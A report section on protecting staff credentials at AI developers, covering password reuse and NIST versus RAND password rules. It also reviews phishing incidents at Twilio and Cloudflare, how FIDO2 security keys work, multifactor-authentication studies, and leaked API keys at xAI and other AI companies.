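Many people know they shouldn't reuse a password, so they add a digit to an old one. Wang and colleagues found that 21 percent of the people in their data had modified a password in a similar way for another service. They sorted the changes into a few types, based on earlier studies and 1,000 password pairs they examined by hand. The most common type was adding or removing a few characters, usually digits and usually at the end. Changing capitalization and swapping characters, such as a zero for the letter "o", were much rarer.

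They then wrote a program that takes a person's known password and tries the most likely changes first. It found 30 percent of the modified passwords within ten guesses and 46.5 percent within 100. A widely used cracking tool found almost none in its first ten guesses, so the program succeeded because it started with the changes people make most often. People's changes are so alike that an attacker needs few examples of them. The program did about as well after learning from 0.1 percent of the modified pairs as from half of them.

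An attacker can spread ten guesses over several days without locking the account. Modified pairs made up 19.3 percent of all pairs, so ten guesses would raise an attacker's chance of getting into a second account from 34 percent to about 40 percent (34.3 + 0.3 × 19.3). The researchers could find no connection between the two passwords in 46.4 percent of pairs, and the program would not help with those. A new password protects an account from this attack only if it is unrelated to the old one.

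### What RAND and NIST ask for

RAND's benchmark for protecting weights has five security levels, from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the most capable states. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the first two contain rules for staff passwords. NIST's rules come from its digital identity guidelines, which are voluntary for companies and which NIST (2025) revised after eight years. The table compares the two sets of rules and includes the earlier NIST edition because RAND cites it.

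| | RAND SL1 | RAND SL2 | NIST, earlier edition | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum strength | Often 8 characters | At least 60 bits of entropy | 8 characters | 15 characters, or 8 if the login also needs another factor |
| Mixture of character types | Often a number and mixed capitalization | As SL1 | Should not require | Must not require |
| Periodic change | None listed | Every several months | Should not require | Must not require |
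| List of banned passwords | None listed | Bars the user's name and similar details | Must check | Must check |

NIST and RAND disagree about periodic password changes. NIST's guidelines say that services "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", where "shall not" marks a prohibition. Instead, a service must force a change when there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password. The earlier edition of the guidelines also advised against periodic changes, but with the weaker "should not". RAND refers to that edition in a note to its SL2 rules but still recommends rotation.

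RAND describes its SL2 rules as examples and says its benchmark is not a standard, so a developer could follow NIST on rotation and still reasonably claim to meet the intent of SL2.

### Character types, length and lists

A bad password can easily satisfy SL1's rule about numbers and capitals. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* says that a person who would have chosen "password" will probably choose "Password1" if a service requires a capital letter and a number, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. "Password1" has nine characters, so it passes SL1. NIST concludes that such rules help less than people once thought and make passwords much harder to use and remember.

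Rules about characters can even reject good passwords. About 19 percent of random 15-character passwords contain no digit, because each character has an 85 in 95 chance of being something else. A system that requires a digit would refuse them, although each has nearly 100 bits of entropy. The requirement does nothing for security, but it is more a nuisance than a danger because a password generator can easily add a digit.

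NIST prefers long passwords and a list of banned ones. Neither is enough alone. For example, "passwordpassword" has 16 characters but is easy to guess. Whenever someone sets or changes a password, the service must compare the whole password, not the words within it, with a list of "commonly used, expected, or compromised" passwords. It must reject any match and tell the user why.

This makes NIST's rule weaker than RAND's in one respect. RAND would bar personal details from any part of a password, while NIST's list might miss a name followed by a few digits. Of Keeper's respondents, 34 percent had used a partner's name or birthday in a work password and 31 percent a child's. An attacker who has studied a particular employee could try such names, so a developer whose staff are likely targets has good reason to keep RAND's rule.

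NIST also sees little benefit in very large lists of banned passwords. It reasons that services already limit failed logins, so a list only needs the passwords an attacker would try before reaching the limit. That makes sense for guessing, but not for credential stuffing, where the attacker needs only one attempt and the password may be one that nobody else uses. To catch a reused password, a company has to check it against a large collection of leaked ones, and repeat the check from time to time because another site may leak the password long after the employee chose it.

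The password length NIST requires depends on whether the login has a second factor. SL1 requires multifactor authentication for all devices and accounts with sensitive access, so eight characters are enough for those under NIST's rules. If nobody regards an account as sensitive, RAND's rule doesn't cover it, and it would need 15 characters if it has only a password. The old test account at Microsoft probably seemed unimportant.

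### Can a company enforce 60 bits?

A login system cannot check RAND's requirement of 60 bits of entropy, because entropy depends on how somebody chose the password, and the system receives only the password itself. NIST uses length instead because, it notes, the entropy of passwords that people choose is hard to estimate. A strength meter that treats "Liverpool2026" as 13 random characters will give it 85 bits, but an attacker who tries football clubs followed by a year will find it almost immediately.

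The 60-bit rule at SL2 makes sense if a program generates the password. Ten random printable characters have about 66 bits of entropy, and five words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 have about 65. But a company can't verify that passwords its staff make up meet the rule. In practice, then, the rule requires a generator, and RAND might have done better to say so. At SL4, RAND explicitly asks for at least 128 bits from a strong random generator.

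A random 15-character password satisfies both organizations' rules on strength. They still disagree about how long the employee may keep it.

### Should companies force people to change passwords?

The usual argument against periodic password changes is that people just make small modifications to the old password. *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, an FAQ on the earlier edition, warns that this gives a false sense of security, because an attacker who knows an old password can apply the same modifications. It also says that forced changes should be rare even when there is a reason for them, because people who expect to replace a password soon are less motivated to choose a good one.

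The figures from Wang and colleagues only partly support the first point. If employees changed their passwords at each deadline as people did between websites, an attacker with the old password would find the new one within ten guesses in about 30 percent of cases. Ten guesses would not be enough in the other 70 percent, so rotation would do some good even with lazy changes. The comparison is indirect, since people may put less effort into a fourth forced change in a year than into a password for a new website.

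The best argument for keeping rotation is that companies often don't know when somebody has stolen a password. NIST requires a change after evidence of compromise, but the evidence can come years late, as it did for many LinkedIn users. An employee who had switched to an unrelated password every few months would have been safe by then. Rotation also locks out people nobody remembers sharing the password with, such as a former colleague or an ex-partner. The usual argument against rotation, that attackers can guess the new password from the old one, doesn't apply if a password manager generates each new password.

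But if employees change passwords every 90 days, a password stolen on a random day still works for another 45 days on average. Changing the password also doesn't remove anything the intruder has set up in the meantime, such as the applications that attackers created at Microsoft. Multifactor authentication protects against a stolen password from the first day, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

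NIST's rule seems better for employees who log in with a second factor, provided that the company checks for leaked passwords. A company that stops requiring regular password changes without making these checks loses a weak protection and doesn't replace it. For an old system that accepts only a password, regularly changing to a newly generated one is still worthwhile until the company can replace the system. Shared passwords should change whenever someone who knows them leaves.

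NIST objects to scheduled password changes because people have to remember their passwords and get tired of inventing new ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to the keys that programs use. Software can receive a new random key every hour without the keys getting weaker, so short-lived credentials work well for machine identities.

### What password managers solve

NIST requires services to allow password managers, and it recommends letting people paste passwords where automatic filling doesn't work. It cites research that people who use managers are more likely to have strong passwords, particularly if the manager includes a generator. A manager also removes the main reason people reuse passwords, which is that nobody can remember 25 good ones. It can replace the cloud documents and text messages that Keeper's survey found people using for passwords, since most company managers let colleagues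 share a password without sending it in readable form.

RAND already asks for single sign-on at SL1, so a password manager is most useful for accounts that single sign-on doesn't cover, such as those at small suppliers or on old equipment.

A password manager puts all of a person's passwords in one place, which then becomes a target. RAND says the attackers who breached LastPass gained access to vast numbers of users' passwords through that one company. NIST says phishing and programs that record keystrokes, like the one used in the LastPass case, work just as well against long, complex passwords as against simple ones. Keeper's claim that its product "would cure the password malpractice" therefore goes too far.

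Companies that store passwords can also make a stolen password file harder to use for credential stuffing. NIST requires them to salt and hash every password. It also recommends another step that uses a secret key, kept apart from the file and ideally in protected hardware. A thief who has the file but not the key can't test guesses against it, so even weak passwords are safe as long as the key stays secret.

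### Do AI developers' staff behave like this?

These studies don't show how staff at frontier AI companies handle passwords. Keeper surveyed employees in many industries, and the leaks mostly contain passwords for consumer websites. RAND interviewed staff at frontier AI companies, but the questions it lists cover threats and security measures, not how their colleagues handle passwords.

It would be rash to assume that staff at an AI developer don't reuse passwords, even though they probably know more about computers than the average employee. About 30 percent of the password pairs of military and government users were identical, though those users presumably had some security training. The staff's average habits also don't matter very much, because attackers needed only one employee's reused password at Dropbox.

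A developer can check for reused passwords without asking employees. When an employee logs in with a password, the system briefly has it in readable form and can compare it with leaked passwords. If it matches one, the developer can require a new password from that employee alone. The developer can also count the accounts that are shared by several people, are outside single sign-on or still belong to people who have left. It would learn more about its own exposure from these checks than from a 2021 national survey.

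## Phished staff logins: Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022

Even a long, random, unique password doesn't protect an account if its owner types it into a fake login page. Phishing uses deceptive messages to trick people into doing this. In the summer of 2022, attackers sent similar text messages to staff at two American companies: Twilio, whose software sends texts and makes calls for other businesses, and Cloudflare, which carries and protects other companies' web traffic. Employees at both companies entered their passwords. The attackers got into Twilio's internal systems, but Cloudflare says they did not get into any of its systems.

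### What happened at the two companies

According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), attackers posing as the company's IT department sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees in mid-July, saying that their passwords had expired or their schedules had changed. Links in the texts led to copies of Twilio's login page at Okta, the single sign-on service that Twilio and Cloudflare both used. Some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to open internal administrative tools and view customer data. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers in its systems on 9 August.

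Twilio had counted about 125 affected customers by 10 August and 209 by the end of the investigation, out of more than 270,000 customers in total. The company found no evidence that the attackers had obtained customers' passwords, authentication tokens or API keys. But the attackers got into the accounts of 93 users of Authy, a Twilio app that generates login codes, and registered additional devices to those accounts.

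According to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, Twilio was one of two services Okta used to deliver text-message login codes for its customers, and Okta switched to an alternative provider after hearing of the breach. A company that relies on text-message codes therefore also depends on the security of its delivery provider's staff logins.

At Cloudflare, at least 76 employees received texts within a minute on 20 July. Cloudflare (2022) reports that three of them typed their username and password into the fake page, which immediately forwarded both to the attackers and was built to ask for a login code next. Instead of codes, Cloudflare's staff each used a security key, a small hardware device needed to log in. The attackers tried the stolen passwords on the genuine login page but could not log in without the key.

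### How much the comparison proves

The security keys probably account for most of the difference, but the comparison alone is weak evidence of this because the companies differed in other ways. A Cloudflare employee first reported the texts about a minute after they went out, and two minutes later the company confirmed that its devices were blocking the fake site. The hosting provider took the site down within 40 minutes. Twilio's attackers kept going for weeks and switched phone carriers and hosting companies whenever someone shut them out, so they had many more chances to fool an employee.

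A company that buys a security key for every employee probably takes more care over security in general, so the keys may not explain all of the difference between Twilio's and Cloudflare's outcomes. Both accounts also come from the companies themselves, and Cloudflare sells several of the products it credits with helping. If keys had failed at another company that summer, that company might not have published anything.

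Twilio does not say which second factor its staff used. It later introduced "stronger two factor precautions", including security keys for everyone, which suggests that its earlier method was weaker. Independent researchers found that the wider campaign collected one-time codes as well as passwords. This probably happened at Twilio too, but the company has not confirmed it.

The best evidence is in Cloudflare's login records, which show attempts that used the correct password but failed because the attackers could not provide the second factor. Neither a quick response nor a well-trained workforce can explain those failures, since the training had already failed and the attackers already had the password. The records can't show whether the attackers would have succeeded if the second factor had been a code instead of a security key. That depends on how each method works.

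### Why codes and approvals can be passed on

A text code is a short number that the login service sends to the user's phone. An authenticator app calculates a similar number from the time and a secret it shares with the service. Either number shows that someone with access to the phone read it recently, but not which page the user typed it into. Attackers can therefore ask for the code on a fake page and enter it on the genuine one before it expires. Cloudflare believes the 2022 campaign worked this way.

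Text codes can also stay valid for hours or even days, according to *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), while app codes usually change every 30 to 60 seconds. An attacker may be able to trick phone company staff into handing over control of the number that receives the text codes.

With push approval, the user confirms a login by tapping a prompt on their phone, so there is no code to steal. But the user may approve a login that an attacker started. Someone who has just typed their password into a fake page expects a prompt, and receives one when the attacker uses the password. Attackers also send repeated prompts until a tired user gives in, or call the user and pretend to be from IT. Some systems make the user copy a number from the login screen to the phone. This prevents careless taps, but a fake page can also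 display the right number.

Attackers no longer need to build their own phishing tools. Cloudflare (2025) describes how it and Microsoft disrupted RaccoonO365, a criminal business that provided phishing as a service and targeted Microsoft 365 logins.

### How a security key or passkey works

Cloudflare's keys follow FIDO2, an open standard for logging in with a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The private key produces digital signatures, which the public key can check but not produce. A passkey is a credential of this type and may be stored on a hardware security key, a phone or a laptop. The device or program that holds it is called the authenticator.

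An employee registers a passkey once for each site:

1. She signs in to the genuine site and asks to add a passkey.
2. The browser passes the site's address to her authenticator.
3. She touches the authenticator or unlocks it with a PIN or fingerprint, and it generates a new key pair for this site alone.
4. The authenticator keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site, which stores it with her account.

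From then on, a login works like this:

1. The site sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to and passes both to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator looks for a key pair that belongs to that site and waits for the employee to touch or unlock it.
4. It signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
5. The site checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent and that the address is its own.

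In simplified notation, the authenticator returns *s* = Sign(private key; challenge, address). The site accepts *s* only if it is a valid signature on this challenge and the site's own address.

If the employee follows a link to a convincing fake site, the browser passes that site's address to the authenticator. The authenticator has no key pair for that address, so the login fails, even if the fake site forwards a challenge from the genuine one. If a faulty authenticator signed the challenge anyway, the signature would cover the wrong address and the genuine site would reject it. An attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier login either, because the challenge has changed.

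The method is phishing-resistant because the proof is bound to the genuine site, so a fake site can't relay it. The employee doesn't have to notice that the site is fake, and she can't give the secret away by mistake because she never sees it. The genuine site doesn't have the secret either, so a thief who steals its database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in. A stolen file of password hashes, by contrast, lets a thief guess passwords offline.

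In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) built two attacks to test these claims. One used a corrupted authenticator that generated keys the attacker already knew. The other changed the browser's list of trusted certificate issuers so that it accepted the attacker's site as genuine. Both require the attacker to have already tampered with the victim's equipment, which a text message with a link does not do. Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

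### Device-bound keys and synced passkeys

A device-bound private key never leaves the hardware that generated it. An attacker can use the key only by getting the device or controlling a computer it is connected to. If the owner loses the device, the key is lost too, so companies usually give each employee two devices.

A synced passkey is stored in a password manager or in an account with a company such as Apple or Google, which copies it to the owner's other devices. Losing a phone therefore does little harm. Synced passkeys protect against fake sites as well as device-bound ones do, because the signature covers the site's address in both cases. But somebody who takes over the syncing account and passes its checks for adding a device may obtain copies of all the passkeys in it. A company that accepts synced passkeys therefore relies partly on the password-recovery process for its employees'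 personal accounts.

For most staff accounts, a synced passkey is much better than a password and a text code. For people who administer a training cluster or can read the weights, device-bound keys are worth the extra trouble. A company can require device-bound keys at registration, because many hardware keys can supply a signed statement from the manufacturer that identifies the key's model.

### What Google measured in 2018

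Doerfler and colleagues, who worked at Google and New York University, studied real attempts to take over Google accounts between February and May 2018. When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof of identity, which it calls a challenge. (This is a broader use of the word than in FIDO2.) They identified three groups of attackers from other data, then checked how often each type of challenge had stopped them. The sample included 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had singled out one of 214 accounts.

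The table gives the percentage of attempts that each method stopped, with the margin of error at 95 percent confidence.

| Method | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100 ± 25 | 100 ± 28 | Two attempts, both stopped |
| Push approval | 100 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 90 ± 9 |
| Text code | 100 ± 1 | 96 ± 1 | 76 ± 6 |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100 ± 3 | 94 ± 7 | Too few cases |
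| Code sent to a backup email address | 100 ± 1 | 92 ± 3 | Too few cases |
| Giving the phone number on file | 100 ± 16 | 26 ± 1 | 50 ± 20 |
| Naming the place of the last login | 100 ± 28 | 10 ± 2 | Too few cases |

Any method that involves a phone stops bots, but about a quarter of targeted attempts got past codes sent by text message. Push approval stopped more of them. Doerfler and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt shows the device and location of whoever is trying to log in. Questions about the user do little to stop phishers, who can ask the same questions on the fake page.

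This study's margin of 28 points implies that only about a dozen phishing attempts involved a security key, though people often cite the study as proof that keys stop all phishing. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), the summary for the public, says that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. That is true, but the research paper mentions only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. The main reason to trust keys is how they work, and these few cases are consistent with that.

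The other figures probably overstate the protection somewhat. An attempt counted as stopped if the attacker gave up or asked for a different challenge, and phishers faced with a text code asked for a different challenge 38 percent of the time. An attacker equipped to relay codes would presumably be more persistent. The figures also come from consumer accounts, and phishing tools have had eight years to improve.

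### What Microsoft measured in 2022

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a study by Microsoft staff, covers accounts at companies and other institutions. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and confirmed which ones attackers had broken into. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate the total. They estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071 percent of accounts without multifactor authentication (about one in 99) and 0.0079 percent of accounts with it (about one in 12,700), a reduction in risk of about 99.2 percent.

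This compares two groups of accounts that were different to begin with. Employers who require a second factor probably also ban weak passwords and close old accounts, so those habits may explain some of the 99.2 percent. Most of the attacks were presumably crude, since few of these ordinary accounts would attract a determined attacker.

A second part of the study is more relevant to a phished employee. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with multifactor authentication where attackers had the right password and tried to use it. The second factor stopped 98.56 percent of these attacks. It failed in 1.66 percent of cases with text codes and in just under 1 percent with Microsoft's authenticator app. Both methods therefore stopped more than 98 percent of the attacks. The researchers describe text codes as 40.8 percent less effective because the app failed about 40 percent less often.

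A failure rate of 1.44 percent is excellent for one account, but a company's risk grows with the number of accounts attacked. If attackers had working passwords for 100 employees, and each attempt had an independent 1.44 percent chance of success, the chance of getting into at least one account would be 1 − 0.9856¹⁰⁰, or about 77 percent. The study did not measure security keys, so its data can't be used to estimate how much they would lower that chance.

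### Newer figures

A small trial from 2025 offers only weak evidence that passkeys improve security. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* describes a deployment to 1,200 users over 12 weeks, with no observed account takeovers. But at the rate that Meyer and colleagues estimated for accounts with any kind of second factor, that many users would have had only about 0.05 takeovers in that time, so there would probably have been none with text codes either.

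The trial is more informative about convenience. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) reports that 98 percent of first login attempts succeeded, the same as with passwords, and that help-desk tickets fell from 12.8 to 0.6 a week per 100 users. The starting rate of 12.8 is surprisingly high, about one ticket a week for every eight users, so other companies should expect a smaller drop.

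Microsoft still says that modern multifactor authentication reduces risk by more than 99 percent. Of the attacks on logins that Microsoft (2025) detected between April and June of that year, more than 97 percent were password guessing, 2.4 percent were thefts of session tokens by malware, and 0.24 percent were relay phishing. These are shares of attacks, not of successful break-ins, and guessing takes so little effort that it will dominate any such count.

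Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that 23 percent of the intrusions Microsoft's responders investigated between July 2025 and June 2026 began with phishing, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) adds that the share for social engineering fell from 15 to 7 percent over the same period. That category must exclude phishing, since its share is smaller than phishing's. Together the two categories rose from 22 to 30 percent, a much smaller increase than for phishing alone, and some of the shift may only reflect how investigators label cases.

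### Stolen sessions and infected laptops

A security key protects the login, but not the session token that the browser holds afterwards. Criminals steal these tokens with infostealers, malicious programs that search a computer for saved passwords and active sessions. People install infostealers by accident, for example with pirated software or through a deceptive advertisement.

The most common infostealer in Microsoft's data was Lumma Stealer, which its makers ran as a service for other criminals. Microsoft counted roughly 268,000 affected Windows devices in the 20 worst-hit countries between 16 March and 16 May 2025, including 15,647 in the United States. In May 2025 Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit led an international operation to disrupt Lumma. Brokers often pass infostealer data to ransomware groups, which use it to get into companies. Microsoft's count does not show how many victims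 used security keys, but a key would not have made it harder to copy a token already on the computer.

Short sessions limit the damage from a stolen token. A token stolen at a random moment works for another 15 days on average if sessions last 30 days, but only four hours if they last eight hours. Twilio shortened the life of its tokens after the breach. Shorter sessions mean staff must log in more often, which is easier to accept if logging in only means touching a security key.

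Device-bound sessions are a better solution where the company's services support them. The browser keeps a private key in the computer's security chip, and the service regularly requires a signature made with that key. A thief who copies the token to another machine can't produce the signature. This extends the idea behind FIDO2 from login to the whole session.

Neither measure helps much while an intruder controls the laptop, because the intruder can use the owner's logged-in session. The fake page used against Cloudflare was designed to download remote-control software after the login step, although no employee got that far. A company can counter this by checking the device as well as the person, and admitting only computers that it manages, keeps up to date and monitors for malware. Engineers who can read weights could also do that work on a separate computer without email or ordinary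 browsing.

### New devices, fallback methods and the help desk

An attacker who gets into an account may try to register their own device so they can return. The attackers did this with the 93 Authy accounts. A company can prevent it by requiring an existing security key for every new registration and notifying the account's owner on another channel.

A related trick uses a login method meant for televisions and other devices without a keyboard, where the user types a short code from the device into a website. The attacker starts such a login and persuades the victim to enter the code. The victim is on the genuine site, so a security key works normally, and completing the login gives the attacker's device access. Microsoft lists this among the methods that bypass multifactor authentication. Most companies can turn off this type of login for staff.

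An account that accepts a text code in place of a security key is only as hard to phish as the text code. Services keep such alternatives because users don't always have the device they need. In one of Google's experiments, according to Thomas and Moscicki, 38 percent of users did not have their phone to hand when prompted for it. As a compromise, Google doesn't let someone who fails one kind of challenge move on to a weaker kind, so some rightful owners have to wait. An employer can be stricter because it can hand out spare keys. It also has to find old accounts that never had a second factor, such as the one Midnight Blizzard used to enter Microsoft.

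As a last resort, the help desk must have some way to let in an employee who has lost every other means of logging in. An attacker can call with a plausible story and ask for a reset. If the help desk agrees, the strength of the original login no longer matters. Staff could once catch impostors by an odd-looking identity document, clumsy writing, the wrong accent or the lack of any trace online. Help Net Security quotes Microsoft as saying that "AI fixes all four simultaneously".

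A voice or a face on a screen is therefore poor proof of identity. In-person recovery, where someone checks the employee's identity before handing over a new key, is much harder to fake. For remote staff, a company can require two people to approve a reset, including a manager who knows the employee and calls them back on a number already on file. Either method may keep someone from working for a day, which is acceptable for an account that can read model weights but probably too long for one used only to book meeting rooms.

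Better staff logins also give attackers a reason to look for other targets. Microsoft reports that attackers are turning to the identities of applications, services and scripts, which often have broad access and weak protection. Many of these still authenticate with bearer secrets, so security keys for staff don't protect them.

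## Keys left in public code: xAI and the Forbes AI 50

An API key works for anyone who has it, and developers regularly publish keys by accident, most visibly on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. In 2025, two people uploaded keys there that gave access to unreleased models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The keys were in files that anybody could read, so an attacker would not have needed to guess a password or trick anyone.

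### How a key ends up in public code

A developer testing a program that uses an AI model may paste the API key into the code or into a settings file next to it, often called ".env". The code sits in a repository, a project folder in which a program called Git records each change as a commit. When the developer uploads the commits to GitHub, the settings file goes with them unless someone has set Git to ignore it.

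GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises developers to add files to a commit one at a time instead of using a command that adds everything. It also recommends keeping keys out of the code, for example by storing them in a secrets manager, a service that passes them to the program when it runs.

Official instructions can lead people to make this mistake. Popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, show the key written directly into a configuration file, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The annual report comes from GitGuardian, which sells leak detection. In 2025, the company found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

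### Why deleting the file isn't enough

If the developer deletes the file that contains the key, Git records the deletion as a new commit, but anyone can still open the earlier commit and read the key. The developer can rewrite the history to remove the key from every commit, but it remains in copies that other people have downloaded and in forks, which are copies under other GitHub accounts. A colleague who works from an old copy may upload the key again without noticing. GitHub warns that a rewrite can also point people to the secret, because anyone with an old copy can see where the two histories differ.

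Deleting the whole repository may not help either. Leon explains in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that data from deleted forks and repositories can stay accessible, and that GitHub designed the site this way. The Stack reports that researchers at Leon's company, Truffle Security, found 40 API keys belonging to an unnamed AI company in a deleted fork.

GitHub therefore tells developers to revoke or replace the secret first. Once a key is revoked, the service that issued it stops accepting it, so any remaining copies are useless. GitHub says this may be all that's needed. Revoking a key doesn't undo anything a stranger has already done with it.

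### The two xAI leaks

On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian's scanner found an xAI API key in a public repository. The key was in an .env file, and the scanner automatically emailed the author of the commit, according to GitGuardian. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, identified the repository's owner as a member of xAI's technical staff. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days after the email.

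By then Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys had publicized the leak on LinkedIn, where GitGuardian's researchers noticed his post. They wrote to xAI's security team, which told them to file a report through HackerOne, a platform that handles reports of security flaws for companies. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity does not say when the key stopped working.

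The key gave its holder the same API access as the employee, covering at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. These included an unreleased model called grok-2.5V, a research version of it, and one named grok-spacex-2024-11-04. GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier thought xAI had fine-tuned some of the models on data from Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. If so, someone who queried the models enough might have learned things those companies keep private, though nobody has shown that this happened.

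GitGuardian's marketing chief told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker could use such access to "tweak" the model. The key let its holder send prompts and read the answers. If "tweak" means changing the weights, nothing in the reported access supports the claim.

The second leak came from Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). On 13 July 2025, he uploaded a script that contained an xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, one of which xAI had created four days earlier. The repository was taken down soon after Caturegli emailed Elez, but the key still worked when the article came out the next day.

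The two leaks are easy to confuse, partly because the July article describes the first leaker as another DOGE employee. The May article, the original account, describes him as a technical staff member at xAI. Adding the 60 models to the 52 may count many of them twice.

Both keys let anyone who had them use models, but neither article reports that weights were stolen. A stranger could have collected the models' answers for distillation or run up costs on xAI's account. Only xAI's logs could show whether strangers used the first key, and the company didn't respond to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment on that leak.

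### What Wiz found at 50 AI companies

The xAI leaks might have been bad luck at one company. *Exposure Report*, by the cloud security company Wiz, looked for leaked secrets at the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic. The list leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft because they are publicly traded.

Wiz assumed that other scanners had already searched the companies' main repositories, so it extended the search in three ways:

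- It searched old commits, deleted forks, the logs of automated jobs and the small snippets of code that GitHub users share.
- It searched the personal repositories of employees and contributors. To find these people, it looked at who followed the company on GitHub, who had contributed code and who used similar account names on other sites, then checked the candidates.
- It looked for types of AI-related keys that ordinary scanners often miss, such as those for Perplexity and Weights and Biases.

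Wiz found verified leaks at 65 percent of the Forbes AI 50 companies with a presence on GitHub. All but a few had one, so that is probably about 30 companies, or 60 percent of the full list. Wiz doesn't define "verified", but in this field it usually means that a test showed the secret worked.

A company counted toward the 65 percent if it had leaked even one secret, whatever the secret opened. In a large group, at least one leak is likely even if each person is unlikely to leak anything. If each of 28 employees had an independent 4 percent chance of having leaked a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.96²⁸, or about 68 percent. So the 65 percent doesn't mean that most developers at these companies are careless, and we can infer little from it about how many of the companies had exposed something valuable.

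Wiz, which sells scanning, set out to show that any AI company with a large enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets", but its results only partly supported this. It found nothing at a company with 60 public repositories and 28 members on GitHub, and it found a leak at one with 14 members and no public repositories. Wiz did not publish the full list of leaks, so outsiders can't check the 65 percent figure. Some individual cases are easier to believe because Wiz names the companies. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had left a key in an MCP configuration file. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had leaked keys that could be used to manage its account on its own monitoring service. Both fixed the problem promptly.

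The most serious leak came from a company that did not allow Wiz to name it. In a deleted fork, Wiz found a token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. Wiz describes the token as "allowing access to about 1K private models". Employees of the company had also leaked several keys for Weights and Biases, a service that records training runs, and these keys exposed the training data of many private models.

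This is the clearest public case of a leaked key that gave access to stored models, but few details are verified. Wiz doesn't say that it downloaded any model files or that the token allowed changes. On Hugging Face, permission to read a private model normally includes permission to download it, so a thief could probably have copied weights with this token, though Wiz reports no theft. It's also unclear how valuable the thousand models were, since a company with so many probably has many small experiments and near-identical versions among them.

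### Microsoft's storage token, 2020 to 2023

In an older case at Microsoft, the leaked credential certainly allowed anyone who had it to alter model files. Microsoft researchers had published image-recognition models through a GitHub repository that linked to the files in Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone with the link whatever access the token's creator chose.

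According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token's creator had made its permissions far too broad. The token gave access to the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of private data besides the public models. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

The token also gave full control, although readers needed only permission to download. Anyone with the token could have deleted or replaced the model files. The files were in a format that can include commands that run when someone loads the file, so an attacker could have used the models to infect the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's repository. Microsoft was already giving the models away, so a thief would have gained nothing by copying them.

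The token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The day after, somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later. It had been exposed for nearly three years.

Microsoft (2023) said the incident had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It also admitted that its own scanner had found the token earlier, but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft has since fixed the cause of that error.

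### How many secrets leak, and how long they last

RAND cites an older figure of 5.5 in every 1,000 GitHub commits exposing a secret. GitGuardian puts the figure for 2025 at 15 per 1,000. The difference does not show that developers have become almost three times as careless.

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion public commits, or 14.8 per 1,000 commits. The 1.5 percent therefore looks like the number of secrets divided by the number of commits, although the report describes it as the share of commits that contain a secret. That share is probably lower, since one commit can contain several secrets. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors in 2025 and improved its filter for false alarms. It reran its data back to 2021 with the new filter, but this doesn't make RAND's older figure comparable.

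In GitGuardian's data, leaked secrets rose by 34 percent in 2025, while commits rose by 42.7 percent. Secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent, so the total grew because people uploaded much more code. Leaked keys for AI services rose faster, by 81 percent to 1,275,105, although some of that increase must come from the new detectors, many of which look for AI keys.

AI coding assistants made leaks more common for a while. GitGuardian found that commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the average rate over the year. The rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without it. The report also gives a yearly average of 3.2 percent, slightly above its own monthly peak of 3.1 percent, so the two figures must be based on different counts, and the decline is more useful than either exact number.

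Leaked secrets often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and over 64 percent in January 2026. These figures cover only secrets that worked when GitGuardian first tested them, although the report's headline applies the 64 percent to all secrets leaked in 2022. GitGuardian also estimates that about a tenth of working secrets carry little risk, for example because they belong to test accounts.

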